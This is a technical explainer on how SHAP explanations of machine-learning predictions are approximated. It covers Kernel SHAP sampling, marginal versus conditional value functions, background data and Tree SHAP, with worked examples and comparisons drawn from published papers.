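# How SHAP is approximated and why its explanations can mislead

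## Shapley values, SHAP and the two approximations

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the difference between the model's output for one input, such as a loan applicant, and the model's average output, and divides it among the input features, such as the applicant's income, age and existing debts. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The rule for dividing the difference comes from Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a way for the players in a cooperative game to share what they have earned together.

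Hardly anyone computes SHAP scores exactly for a large model. The exact calculation goes through every combination of features, which takes too long with more than about ten features, and it requires knowing how the features depend on one another, which people seldom do. Software therefore makes two approximations. It tries only a sample of the combinations, and it often fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. More computing time reduces the error from sampling but not the error from assuming independence. Even a correct score can mislead a reader who takes it as the answer to a question that Shapley values do not address.

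### What a feature attribution is for

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number meant to measure how much it contributed to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. In the attribution, sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu. The paper also describes a case where the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the outcome in both the training and the validation data. A model that relies on the ID scores well on every accuracy test available before deployment. This flaw is very hard to spot in the raw data, but easy to spot when "patient ID" appears near the top of an attribution.

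An attribution always compares the input with something, and the choice of comparison matters even for a linear model. Multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient compares the input with a row of zeros, which is often an arbitrary choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender scores zero under one coding of gender and −10 under the reverse coding, although the two versions of the model are equivalent. SHAP compares the model's prediction for the input with its average prediction.

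Attribution is harder when a model's features interact. If two features raise the output only in combination, no coefficient gives each feature's contribution, so some rule has to divide the increase between them.

### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule applies to any game in which players can team up. A coalition S is a subset of the players, and a value function v(S) assigns each coalition a payoff. In the example that Chen and colleagues use, v(S) is a company's profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work, and the question is what to pay each of them. With M players, player j receives

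$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where 𝓜 is the set of all players and |S| is the number of players in S. The bracket at the end is what j adds to coalition S. The fraction in front is a probability. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S are already there when j walks in. The Shapley value is therefore j's average addition over all possible orders of arrival, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, write it that way too. When the thing to explain is a prediction, the features are the players, and a coalition is a set of features whose values the calculation treats as known.

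Suppose there are three features. Feature 1 is worth one point by itself. Features 2 and 3 are worth one point together and nothing apart. So v(S) is 1 if S contains feature 1, plus 1 if S contains both 2 and 3. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
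| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Feature 2 can join four coalitions: the empty one, {1}, {3} and {1, 3}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. It adds a point only when feature 3 is already present, so its value is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

Shapley values have four desirable properties, and Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the whole amount, here 2. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score, as features 2 and 3 do. The dummy property means that a player who never adds anything to any coalition gets zero. Linearity means that if a game is the sum of two games, each player's score is the sum of the scores in the two. These properties are enough to solve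 the example without averaging. The game splits into one where only feature 1 matters and one where only the pair matters. In the first, features 2 and 3 are dummies, so feature 1 gets the whole point. In the second, feature 1 is a dummy, and features 2 and 3 get half a point each by symmetry.

The rule also seems to fit how people share credit. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people recruited online how to split the money in a short story. Three men answer five, four and zero quiz questions correctly, and together they earn one dollar for each correct answer by the best scorer. The Shapley division is 3, 2 and 0 dollars, and people's answers were much closer to SHAP than to the other methods compared. This is some evidence for the rule. But the story gives the payoff for every possible team, so the result doesn't help with the harder problem of defining v(S) when the "team" is a set of features.

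Lundberg and Lee (2017) made a mistake in arguing that SHAP's scores are unique. They replaced Shapley's four properties with a different list, which included a condition called consistency: if a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same when the model changes, its score must not fall. They claimed that this made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, worked through another in full. Suppose v is 0 for no features, 1 for either of two features alone and 3 for both. A rule that always adds feature 2 first, and gives each feature whatever it adds, gives 2 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, though the features are interchangeable and each has a Shapley value of 1.5. This rule satisfies every condition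 on the 2017 list. Van Batenburg also found that the weights printed in the 2017 theorem are wrong, because the scores in his test case add up to 1 instead of 2. Neither error invalidates the method, since he proves uniqueness with symmetry restored, the weights corrected and the conditions stated slightly more carefully.

Sundararajan and Najmi raise the more serious objection that Shapley's theorem gives a unique division only for a given v(S), and a machine-learning model does not come with one. Different authors choose different definitions of v(S), so their scores differ, sometimes greatly, even though each score is the unique Shapley value for its v(S).

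### How SHAP defines the game

A trained model takes a complete row of feature values and returns a number. Most models have no output for a row with the income missing. Lundberg and Lee dealt with this by defining v(S) as the output to be expected when only the features in S are known:

$$v(S)=E\,[\,f(x)\mid x_S=x_S^*\,]$$

Here f is the model, x* is the row to explain, and x_S denotes the features in S. The value is the model's average prediction when S is empty, and the prediction for x* when S contains every feature. By efficiency, the scores add up to the difference between these two predictions. In *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) give the example of a car accident model, where one driver's scores add up to the difference between her predicted probability of a crash and the mean probability over everyone with a licence.

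The definition is an ideal, and the 2017 paper moves away from it in steps. With S̄ for the features outside S, the chain runs:

$$E[f(x)\mid x_S]\;=\;E_{x_{\bar S}\mid x_S}[f(x)]\;\approx\;E_{x_{\bar S}}[f(x)]\;\approx\;f\bigl([x_S,\,E[x_{\bar S}]]\bigr)$$

The equals sign rewrites the expectation as an average over possible values of the unknown features, weighted by how likely those values are given the known ones. The first approximation drops the condition "given the known ones" and weights the values by how likely they are overall. This doesn't change the result if the known features carry no information about the unknown ones, which is the independence assumption. The second approximation sets each unknown feature to its mean and runs the model once, instead of averaging the model's output over many values. This is only guaranteed to give the same result if the model is linear, because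 otherwise the output at the average input can differ from the average output.

A small example shows the error each approximation introduces. Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always equal, both 0 in half of all rows and both 1 in the other half (Sundararajan and Najmi use this distribution for a related point). The row to explain is (1, 1). If only the first feature is known, the second must also be 1, so v is 1. Under the independence assumption, the second feature is 0 half the time, so v falls to 0.5. If neither feature is known, v should be the true average output, 0.5, but using a row of means gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Since the model's output for this row is 1, the scores would then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

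When the features are independent and the model is linear, all the versions agree, and a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Aas and colleagues know of no similarly explicit formula for dependent features and non-linear models.

### Two separate obstacles

Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, attribute the subject's difficulty to two sources and sort 24 algorithms by how each handles them. The two sources are easy to confuse because both produce wrong numbers.

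One approximation is needed because there are usually too many coalitions to evaluate. M features form 2^M coalitions, which is 8 for three features, 1,024 for ten and about 1.07 billion for thirty. Each coalition needs its own v(S), usually an average over many runs of the model. At 100 runs per coalition, explaining one prediction with thirty features would take more than 100 billion runs. The usual remedy is to evaluate only a sample of the coalitions or of the orders in which features arrive. Kernel SHAP, for example, samples coalitions and estimates the Shapley values by regression. The estimate then has sampling error, which is the difference between it and the exact Shapley value for the same value function.

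The other obstacle is that the definition requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, which, as Aas and colleagues note, is rarely known. A faster computer would not solve this. Estimating the distribution from exactly matching rows in the data works badly. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which very few people in a dataset will have, perhaps only the person whose prediction is being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a row is unique in the data, fixing any one feature leaves only that row. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets the whole gap, and after averaging, all features get equal scores, however the model uses them. Including everyone within 0.025 feet helps, but someone has to choose that width, and too few rows match when many features are fixed at once.

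So people model the distribution instead, either by assuming it is Gaussian or by training a generative model to produce plausible values. Others skip the distribution and fit a regression that predicts the model's output from the known features alone. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) compared many such methods on simulated data with a known distribution. They used only eight features, which makes 256 coalitions, and computed every one to avoid sampling error. Methods that assume Gaussian or near-Gaussian data did very well when the data were Gaussian, but their accuracy dropped notably with another distribution. TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, gave the best results in most of their experiments and was only slightly behind in the rest.

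This is real progress on the second obstacle. But outside a simulation there is normally no true value to check the estimate against, so a user cannot tell how far off it is.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

The cheap way out is to stop at the third expression in the chain. A marginal value function fills in the unknown features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones. In practice the software takes a sample of rows, the background data, overwrites the known features in each with the values from the row to explain, runs the model on the results and averages:

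$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S^*,\,x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here K is the number of background rows. A conditional value function fills in the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones, as the original definition requires. The literature also calls the conditional version "observational" and the marginal version "interventional". Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two are equal when the features are independent. Otherwise they define different games, which generally have different Shapley values.

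Two papers from 2026 disagree about which version of SHAP is the usual one, though both cite the 2017 paper. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional version the most common, while Olsen and Christensen describe the conditional one as standard. Both have a point, because Kumar and colleagues compare each method's definition with what its algorithm computes and find that Kernel SHAP has a conditional definition but a marginal computation. The name "SHAP" doesn't identify the version, so anyone who reads a SHAP chart has to find out which one produced it.

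The marginal version runs the model on inputs that make no sense. For example, a model might use both weight and body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) to make a prediction for a person who weighs 120 kilograms. For a coalition that includes weight but not body mass index, the marginal method takes the index from some other row, where it may well be 19. A person with both values would be 2.51 metres tall. Such an input is an off-distribution point, a synthetic row with a combination of values that real data rarely or never contain. A conditional method would draw the index only from values found among people who weigh 120 kilograms.

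Kumar and colleagues give a clearer example, a dataset in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. If we fix the first two and draw the third at random, nearly every resulting row breaks that rule. The training data contained no rows like these, so training did not constrain the model's output on them. The average still gives those outputs the same weight as any others. Two models could therefore agree on every real person and still receive different marginal scores.

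Marginal filling at least keeps the unknown features consistent with each other, since they come from the same background row. A cruder variant draws each unknown feature separately. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes the problem of impossible inputs worse, but reports that the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest of those they saw. That is a little worrying, since users can't judge from an explanation's clarity whether the inputs behind it could exist.

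The conditional version requires extra modelling, and it can give a feature credit for what it reveals about other features, which not everyone wants. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in this family of methods. It reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for nearly all purposes, because in their view the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues favour the conditional version and object to evaluating a model on combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data. Chen and colleagues would use marginal scores to find out how the model computes its output from its inputs, and conditional scores to find out what information its predictions depend on. They also caution that "interventional", as a name for the marginal version, refers only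 to changing the numbers given to the model. A large marginal score for body mass index does not mean that losing weight would change the person's health, or even that it would change the prediction by that amount, since weight would change too.

The dispute seems to be about what the score should mean, so more computation won't settle it.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, is SHAP's best-known rival and one of the methods SHAP builds on. It explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour near the input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and runs the original model on each copy. It then weights the copies by their similarity to the original input and fits a linear model with a limited number of features to the results.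 The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. The altered copies can be as unrealistic as SHAP's, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists instability among the method's weaknesses, since a small change in the sampling can change the explanation considerably. LIME also makes a somewhat different comparison. As Aas and colleagues point out, it compares the driver in their accident example with drivers similar to her, whereas SHAP compares her with all drivers. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and in general its scores lack the four Shapley properties. However, Lundberg and Lee found that one particular choice of weights makes the same kind of regression return exact Shapley values, provided that it includes every coalition.

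## Kernel SHAP and the error from sampling coalitions

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample of coalitions. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model. While preparing their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that a formula equivalent to this regression had already appeared in a 1988 econometrics article by Charnes and colleagues.

### From coalitions to scores

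To explain one prediction, the software goes through three steps:

1. It chooses a number of coalitions.
2. It estimates v(S) for each coalition with the marginal method: it fills in the unknown features from the background data, runs the model and averages the outputs.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from the membership of S. Each feature's coefficient is its score.

In this linear model, a coalition is worth v(∅), the average prediction, plus the coefficients of its members. The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors under one condition:

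$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<M}\pi(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j=v(\mathcal M)-v(\emptyset)$$

The condition guarantees efficiency, no matter how few coalitions the sample contains. It also removes one unknown. If three scores must add up to 2, the third is 2 − φ₁ − φ₂, and ordinary least squares can find φ₁ and φ₂.

The weights π are the "kernel" in the method's name. For a coalition of s features out of M, the weight is

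$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four features, the formula gives a weight of 1/4 to each coalition of one feature, 1/8 to each coalition of two and 1/4 to each coalition of three. For the empty and the full coalition it divides by zero, so their weight is infinite and the fit must match them exactly. The intercept v(∅) and the condition on the sum ensure that it does. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights on every coalition returns the exact Shapley values.

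LIME's heuristic weights are higher for altered copies that are more similar to the original input. A copy that keeps three of four features therefore gets more weight than a copy that keeps one, while the Shapley kernel gives both the same weight.

The earlier three-feature game, where feature 1 is worth a point alone and features 2 and 3 are worth a point together, shows the difference. The Shapley kernel gives all six intermediate coalitions the same weight, 1/3, and the fit returns 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If we keep the condition on the sum but double the weight of the two-feature coalitions, to imitate a preference for similar copies, the fit returns about 0.89, 0.56 and 0.56. Feature 1 adds exactly one point to every coalition it joins, so a score of 0.89 is hard to defend.

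Even with the right weights, the linear model misses the true v(S) by half a point in four of the six coalitions, because a sum of separate coefficients cannot represent that features 2 and 3 are worth something only together. The coefficients are still correct when the regression includes every coalition, because these errors balance out, but they may not balance out when some coalitions are missing.

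### What happens when coalitions are missing

Suppose the software evaluates only the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, which have values 1, 0 and 1. The linear model can match all three exactly with φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0. Since the scores must add up to 2, φ₃ is 1. The correct scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so feature 3 has received all of the point that it should share with feature 2. This error isn't visible in the output, because the scores have the right sum and the fit has no residual error.

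Now suppose the software evaluates {2} and its complement {1, 3}, the coalition of all the other features. The coalition {2} is worth 0, which implies φ₂ = 0. The coalition {1, 3} is worth 1 and the total is 2, which implies φ₂ = 1. The two coalitions have equal weight, so least squares gives the midpoint, 0.5, which is correct. For φ₁ and φ₃, this pair determines only their sum, 1.5. Adding the pair {1} and {2, 3} fixes φ₁ at 1 and therefore φ₃ at 0.5, so the four coalitions give all three scores exactly.

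This is paired sampling: whenever the software draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement. Under the condition on the sum, a pair always says the same thing about the group S as a whole:

$$\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\;\approx\;\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)+\bigl(v(\mathcal M)-v(\bar S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first bracket is what the group contributes when it is added before all the other features, and the second is what it contributes when it is added last. A single coalition gives only one of the two. Suppose one point of the prediction requires two features together, and the group contains one of them. The group then contributes nothing when added first and the whole point when added last. The average is half a point, which is the share the Shapley value assigns.

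Kernel SHAP with paired sampling recovers the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features and the sample contains enough different pairs to determine every score. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit the general proof to Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*. The result does not hold when three features interact. If the prediction gains a point only when all three are present, each should get a third of it, but in a pair that separates one feature from the other two, that feature gets half. The estimate then depends on which pairs are in the sample.

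Fumagalli and colleagues also give a more general explanation. They split any game into an odd part, half the difference between v(S) and v(S̄), and an even part, half their sum. They show that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. In the three-feature game, adding five points to both {2} and {1, 3} would not change any feature's Shapley value. If both coalitions were sampled, the estimate of φ₂ would not change either, because they would now give 5 and −4, which still average 0.5. An estimate from {2} alone would be badly wrong. Pairing lets the regression fit the odd part without interference from the even part.

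Whether pairing always helps is less clear. Mayer and Wüthrich offer a proof that it does, and in their worked example 256 draws gave very accurate estimates on average. Fumagalli and colleagues caution that pairing isn't guaranteed to do better, because a fixed budget then allows only half as many independent draws. In their tests with 10,000 coalitions, though, the unpaired versions did worse on every dataset.

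### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by following their definition more directly than Kernel SHAP does. It draws a random order of the features, adds them one at a time and records how much v changes at each step. It then repeats this with other orders and averages each feature's changes. One order takes M + 1 evaluations of v, including the empty and full coalitions, and gives one observation for every feature. The changes along an order add up to v(𝓜) − v(∅), so the scores have the correct sum without any extra condition.

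On the three-feature game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives scores of 1, 0 and 1, the same wrong answer as the three-coalition regression. The reverse order, 3, 2, 1, gives 1, 1 and 0. Averaging the two gives the correct scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging works for the same reason as pairing, because the coalitions along the reverse order are the complements of those along the original. For any two features, each comes after the other in exactly one of the two orders. The permutation explainer in the shap library, the standard open-source implementation, goes through each order in both directions.

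With the same value function, permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP approach the same scores as the sample grows. They agree exactly if permutation sampling covers every order and Kernel SHAP covers every coalition. They also agree after very few evaluations if the features don't interact, or if interactions involve at most two features and both methods use pairing. In other cases they differ by sampling error, so a disagreement between them is a sign that at least one sample is too small.

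Lundberg and Lee originally compared Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling values, a method that samples separately for each feature. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other only 3 of 100, and repeated every estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP's regression needed fewer runs of the model, and its advantage was larger when they added a penalty that favours scores of zero. The penalty seems reasonable for a tree that ignores 97 features, but it helps most when few features matter. Shapley sampling values was also a weak baseline, because a permutation sampler uses each order it draws for all the features at once.

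### How many coalitions are enough?

In recent releases, the shap library's Kernel SHAP evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default. With up to eleven features this covers every coalition, so sampling adds no error. With thirty features it covers 2,108 out of about 1.07 billion. The accuracy depends mainly on how strongly the features interact and much less on the fraction of coalitions sampled. If v were exactly additive, a few dozen well-chosen coalitions would be enough for thirty features.

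In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times and split the error into bias, the systematic deviation from the true scores, and variance, the scatter between runs. Nearly all of the error was variance. They also derived a version of Kernel SHAP that provably has no bias, but it was much noisier. Across four datasets, it needed between about 24 and 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. Paired sampling, which they also proposed, worked much better. Without it, the original method needed 2.5 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy on a breast cancer dataset, 13.7 times as many on a German credit dataset, and about 9 times as many on average over the four datasets.

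The variance of Kernel SHAP's estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions. Covert and Lee proved this for the unbiased version and observed it for the original. The typical error therefore falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many coalitions.

This regularity also helps in deciding when to stop sampling. Covert and Lee suggest computing several independent estimates from small batches of coalitions while the main run continues. The spread of these estimates, scaled down for the larger sample, gives the uncertainty of the final scores. They stop when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Suppose that gap is 0.4 and the largest standard deviation after 1,000 coalitions is 0.02. The target is 0.004, which is five times smaller, so the run needs about 25 times as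 many coalitions, or 25,000.

Few SHAP charts have error bars, and a single run of an estimator gives no indication of its variance, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) points out. The study, which computes exact scores for neural networks, measured this variance by running Kernel SHAP 100 times with the largest sample its hardware could hold. The 100 runs took a total of 346, 123 and 351 seconds on three datasets, and on two of them the exact computation was faster. Covert and Lee's batches avoid most of this extra computation.

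### Better estimators since 2020

Later work has tried to get more accuracy from the same number of coalitions. To measure accuracy, researchers need to know the true scores. They either evaluate every coalition, which is possible with few features, or explain a tree-based model, for which exact algorithms exist. The usual measure is the relative squared error, which is the squared distance between the estimated and true scores divided by the squared size of the true scores. A value of 0.01 means the estimates are off by about a tenth of the overall size of the true scores.

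Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how coalitions are sampled for the regression. Kernel SHAP favors very small and very large coalitions. With thirty features, it draws a coalition of size 1 nearly eight times as often as one of size 15. Musco and Witter instead sample according to leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much each data point can influence a regression. They proved that the leverage score of a coalition of size s is one divided by the number of coalitions of that size, so the software doesn't have to compute a separate score for each of a billion coalitions. It picks a size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a coalition of that size. It also adjusts the regression weights so that the target stays the same.

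Their method, Leverage SHAP, is guaranteed with high probability to find a nearly optimal fit using a number of evaluations roughly proportional to M log M. The guarantee for the scores is weaker when the best linear fit leaves a large part of the game unexplained, and in their experiments the errors grew in such cases. They tested the method on eight datasets with only ten evaluations per feature. On the hardest, a dataset about communities, the median relative squared error was 0.088 for plain Kernel SHAP, 0.016 for the shap library's optimised version and 0.009 for Leverage SHAP. Taking square roots, these errors are about 30%, 13% and 10% of the overall size of the scores.

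Most of the improvement there came from two refinements that the library already had. One is pairing, which cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size tested. The other is avoiding repeated draws of the same coalition, which matters most with few features. The iris dataset has four features and so only 16 coalitions, which means 40 evaluations are more than enough for an exact answer. With 40 evaluations, plain Kernel SHAP still had a mean error of 0.033 because it used some of them on coalitions it had already evaluated.

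Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, go further and replace the linear model with decision trees fitted to the sampled values of v. Trees can represent interactions, and their Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. The trees won't match v perfectly, so the method, called Tree MSR, estimates the Shapley values of the remaining difference by sampling and adds them to those of the trees. This works because Shapley values are linear. To avoid bias, the method fits several sets of trees and corrects each set with coalitions that were not used to fit it.

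With 40 evaluations per feature, Witter and colleagues report these averages over eight datasets:

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP (library version) | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

On average, Permutation SHAP has about 11 times the squared error of Tree MSR, and Kernel SHAP about 6.5 times. Measured by the square root of that error, even the worst method is off by only a few per cent on these datasets, which few readers of a bar chart would notice. The order of the methods also reverses in some cases, such as the breast cancer data, where permutation sampling had less than half the error of Kernel SHAP.

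Fitting trees can work well even when the model being explained is not made of trees, as the models on the larger datasets were. Witter and colleagues used neural networks for the smaller datasets, and on one of these, the Adult income data, Tree MSR's error was about 31 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. But Tree MSR needs enough coalitions to learn from, and it does worse than Kernel SHAP when few are sampled.

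In one of the broadest comparisons of 2026, Fumagalli and colleagues tested eleven estimators on eight games of 14 to 101 features, with budgets of roughly 100 evaluations per feature. Their own method, OddSHAP, uses trees only to find the strongest interactions, which it then adds to the regression. It leaves out all even interactions because they cannot affect a Shapley value. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the regression-adjusted method, 3.25 for Leverage SHAP and 5.6 for permutation sampling. In a test with a budget of 10,000 coalitions, Leverage SHAP's error was at least six times OddSHAP's on every game tested, and 62 times on one of them.

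The same comparison gives some reason to doubt that the ranking is universal. On a breast cancer game with thirty features, the regression-adjusted method had about nine times the error of Leverage SHAP. Another competitor, which assumes that no interaction involves five or more features, had less than a sixth of OddSHAP's error on that game, where the model was tree-based, but about 35 times its error on a language model. Fumagalli and colleagues found that such large interactions were negligible in the tree-based models and substantial in the neural networks. An estimator's accuracy thus depends on the model it explains, and a user who has only black-box access usually doesn't know in advance which interactions the model contains. The time for OddSHAP's regression also grows with the cube of the budget. This hardly matters if each run of the model is slow, but the regression can take up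 most of the running time if the model is fast and the budget large.

### The background data

For each coalition, Kernel SHAP runs the model once per background row. With thirty features, the default is 2,108 coalitions. If there are 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction takes about 211,000 runs, and explaining a thousand takes about 211 million.

Kernel SHAP in the shap library requires the user to supply a background, and the library prints a warning if it has more than 100 rows. The warning suggests shortening the background by taking a random sample of the rows or by summarising them with k-means, which groups similar rows into k clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre. The two methods introduce different errors.

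Using a random sample of background rows adds noise to v(S) but doesn't bias it, and four times as many rows halve the typical error. This noise shows up when the run is repeated with a new background, but not when only the coalitions are redrawn, because all the coalitions in a run share the same rows. Musco and Witter also tested their estimator with noisy values of v(S), and it matched or beat the other methods when the noise was low or moderate.

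Using cluster centres as the background changes the value function itself. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for debts above 50,000 dollars and 0 otherwise, and 5 of 100 background applicants are above that line, so the average output is 0.05. If k-means groups those five, who each owe 54,000, with five who each owe 30,000, their centre is at 42,000. The model then outputs 0 for every centre, so the estimated average output is 0, and the scores for an applicant who owes 60,000 add up to 1 instead of 0.95. The library weights each centre by the number of rows it stands for, but this doesn't correct the error, because no centre is above 50,000.

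For a linear model, the weighted averages are still correct if the centres are exact cluster means. Otherwise the result depends on how much the model's output varies within each cluster. By default, the library rounds each feature of a centre to the nearest value found in the data, so that a yes-or-no feature does not become 0.4, but the combination of values can still be one that no real row contains. A summary of the background is sensible for a quick first look, but a random sample is easier to check because the user can double its size and see whether the scores change.

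### Convergence to the wrong number

All these methods converge on the Shapley values of the value function they are given. Kernel SHAP uses the marginal value function by default, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, so sampling more coalitions cannot correct the error from assuming that features are independent. The same regression would estimate conditional Shapley values if the second step supplied conditional values of v(S).

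In the earlier example with weight and body mass index, sampling more coalitions runs the model more times on impossibly tall people, and using more background rows makes the average of the outputs more precise. Covert and Lee's error bars would still shrink, because they measure only the estimate's distance from the marginal score.

The benchmarks don't measure this problem either. Witter and colleagues, for instance, replaced unknown features with values from one fixed comparison row to compute both the estimates and the "true" scores, so an estimator could have zero error on their test and still be far from the conditional score.

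## Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP, the shortcuts for particular models

Kernel SHAP has to sample coalitions because it uses only the model's outputs. An algorithm that also uses the model's internal structure can sometimes avoid sampling. Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision trees and sums of trees, usually in a fraction of a second. Deep SHAP computes approximate Shapley values for neural networks. Both still need a value function, and the original version of Tree SHAP uses one that is neither marginal nor conditional.

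### How Tree SHAP avoids listing the coalitions

A decision tree runs each input through yes-or-no tests on single features until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees add or average the outputs of many such trees. Because Shapley values are linear, Tree SHAP can compute them for each tree separately and then combine them in the same way.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced Tree SHAP with a value function that follows the tree's branches. At a test on a known feature, the calculation takes the same branch as the input being explained. At a test on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went down it. This path-dependent version needs no background data because the trained model already stores the row counts.

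Suppose a decision tree has two binary features. In the training data, 40% of rows are (1, 1), 10% are (1, 0), 10% are (0, 1) and 40% are (0, 0). The tree outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for everything else, and we want to explain its output for (1, 1). It tests feature 1 first, then tests feature 2 only if feature 1 is 1. Half of all rows pass the first test, and 80% of those pass the second.

Only one leaf has a non-zero output, so v(S) is the weight with which the calculation arrives there. That weight is a product of one factor per feature. Feature 1 contributes a factor of 1 if it is known and 0.5 if it is not, and feature 2 contributes 1 or 0.8. A single product covers all four coalitions:

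$$(0.5+y)(0.8+y)=0.4+1.3\,y+y^2$$

The power of y counts the known features. The constant term, 0.4, is v(∅). The coefficient of y, 1.3, is v({1}) + v({2}), and the coefficient of y², 1, is v({1, 2}). To score feature 1, we remove its factor, which leaves 0.8 + y, and multiply by 1 − 0.5, the change in that factor when feature 1 becomes known. The result is 0.4 + 0.5y, so feature 1 adds 0.4 to the empty coalition and 0.5 to {2}. Each contribution has a Shapley weight of one half, so the score is 0.45.

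The method saves no work with two features, but it does on longer paths. If a path tests ten different features, the product represents 1,024 coalitions with only eleven coefficients. These are enough because the Shapley formula weights a coalition by its size alone. Multiplying in or removing a factor takes about as many steps as the path has features, so the work per leaf grows with the square of that number. Features that the path doesn't test are dummies for that leaf and add no work.

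Tree SHAP's running time is proportional to TLD² for T trees with at most L leaves each and a maximum depth of D. Evaluating every coalition of M features would take time proportional to TL2^M. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, Tree SHAP needs roughly 10⁸ steps, compared with roughly 10³⁶ for evaluating every coalition. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report that Tree SHAP took 0.08 seconds on such a model. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that sampling-based methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease dataset.

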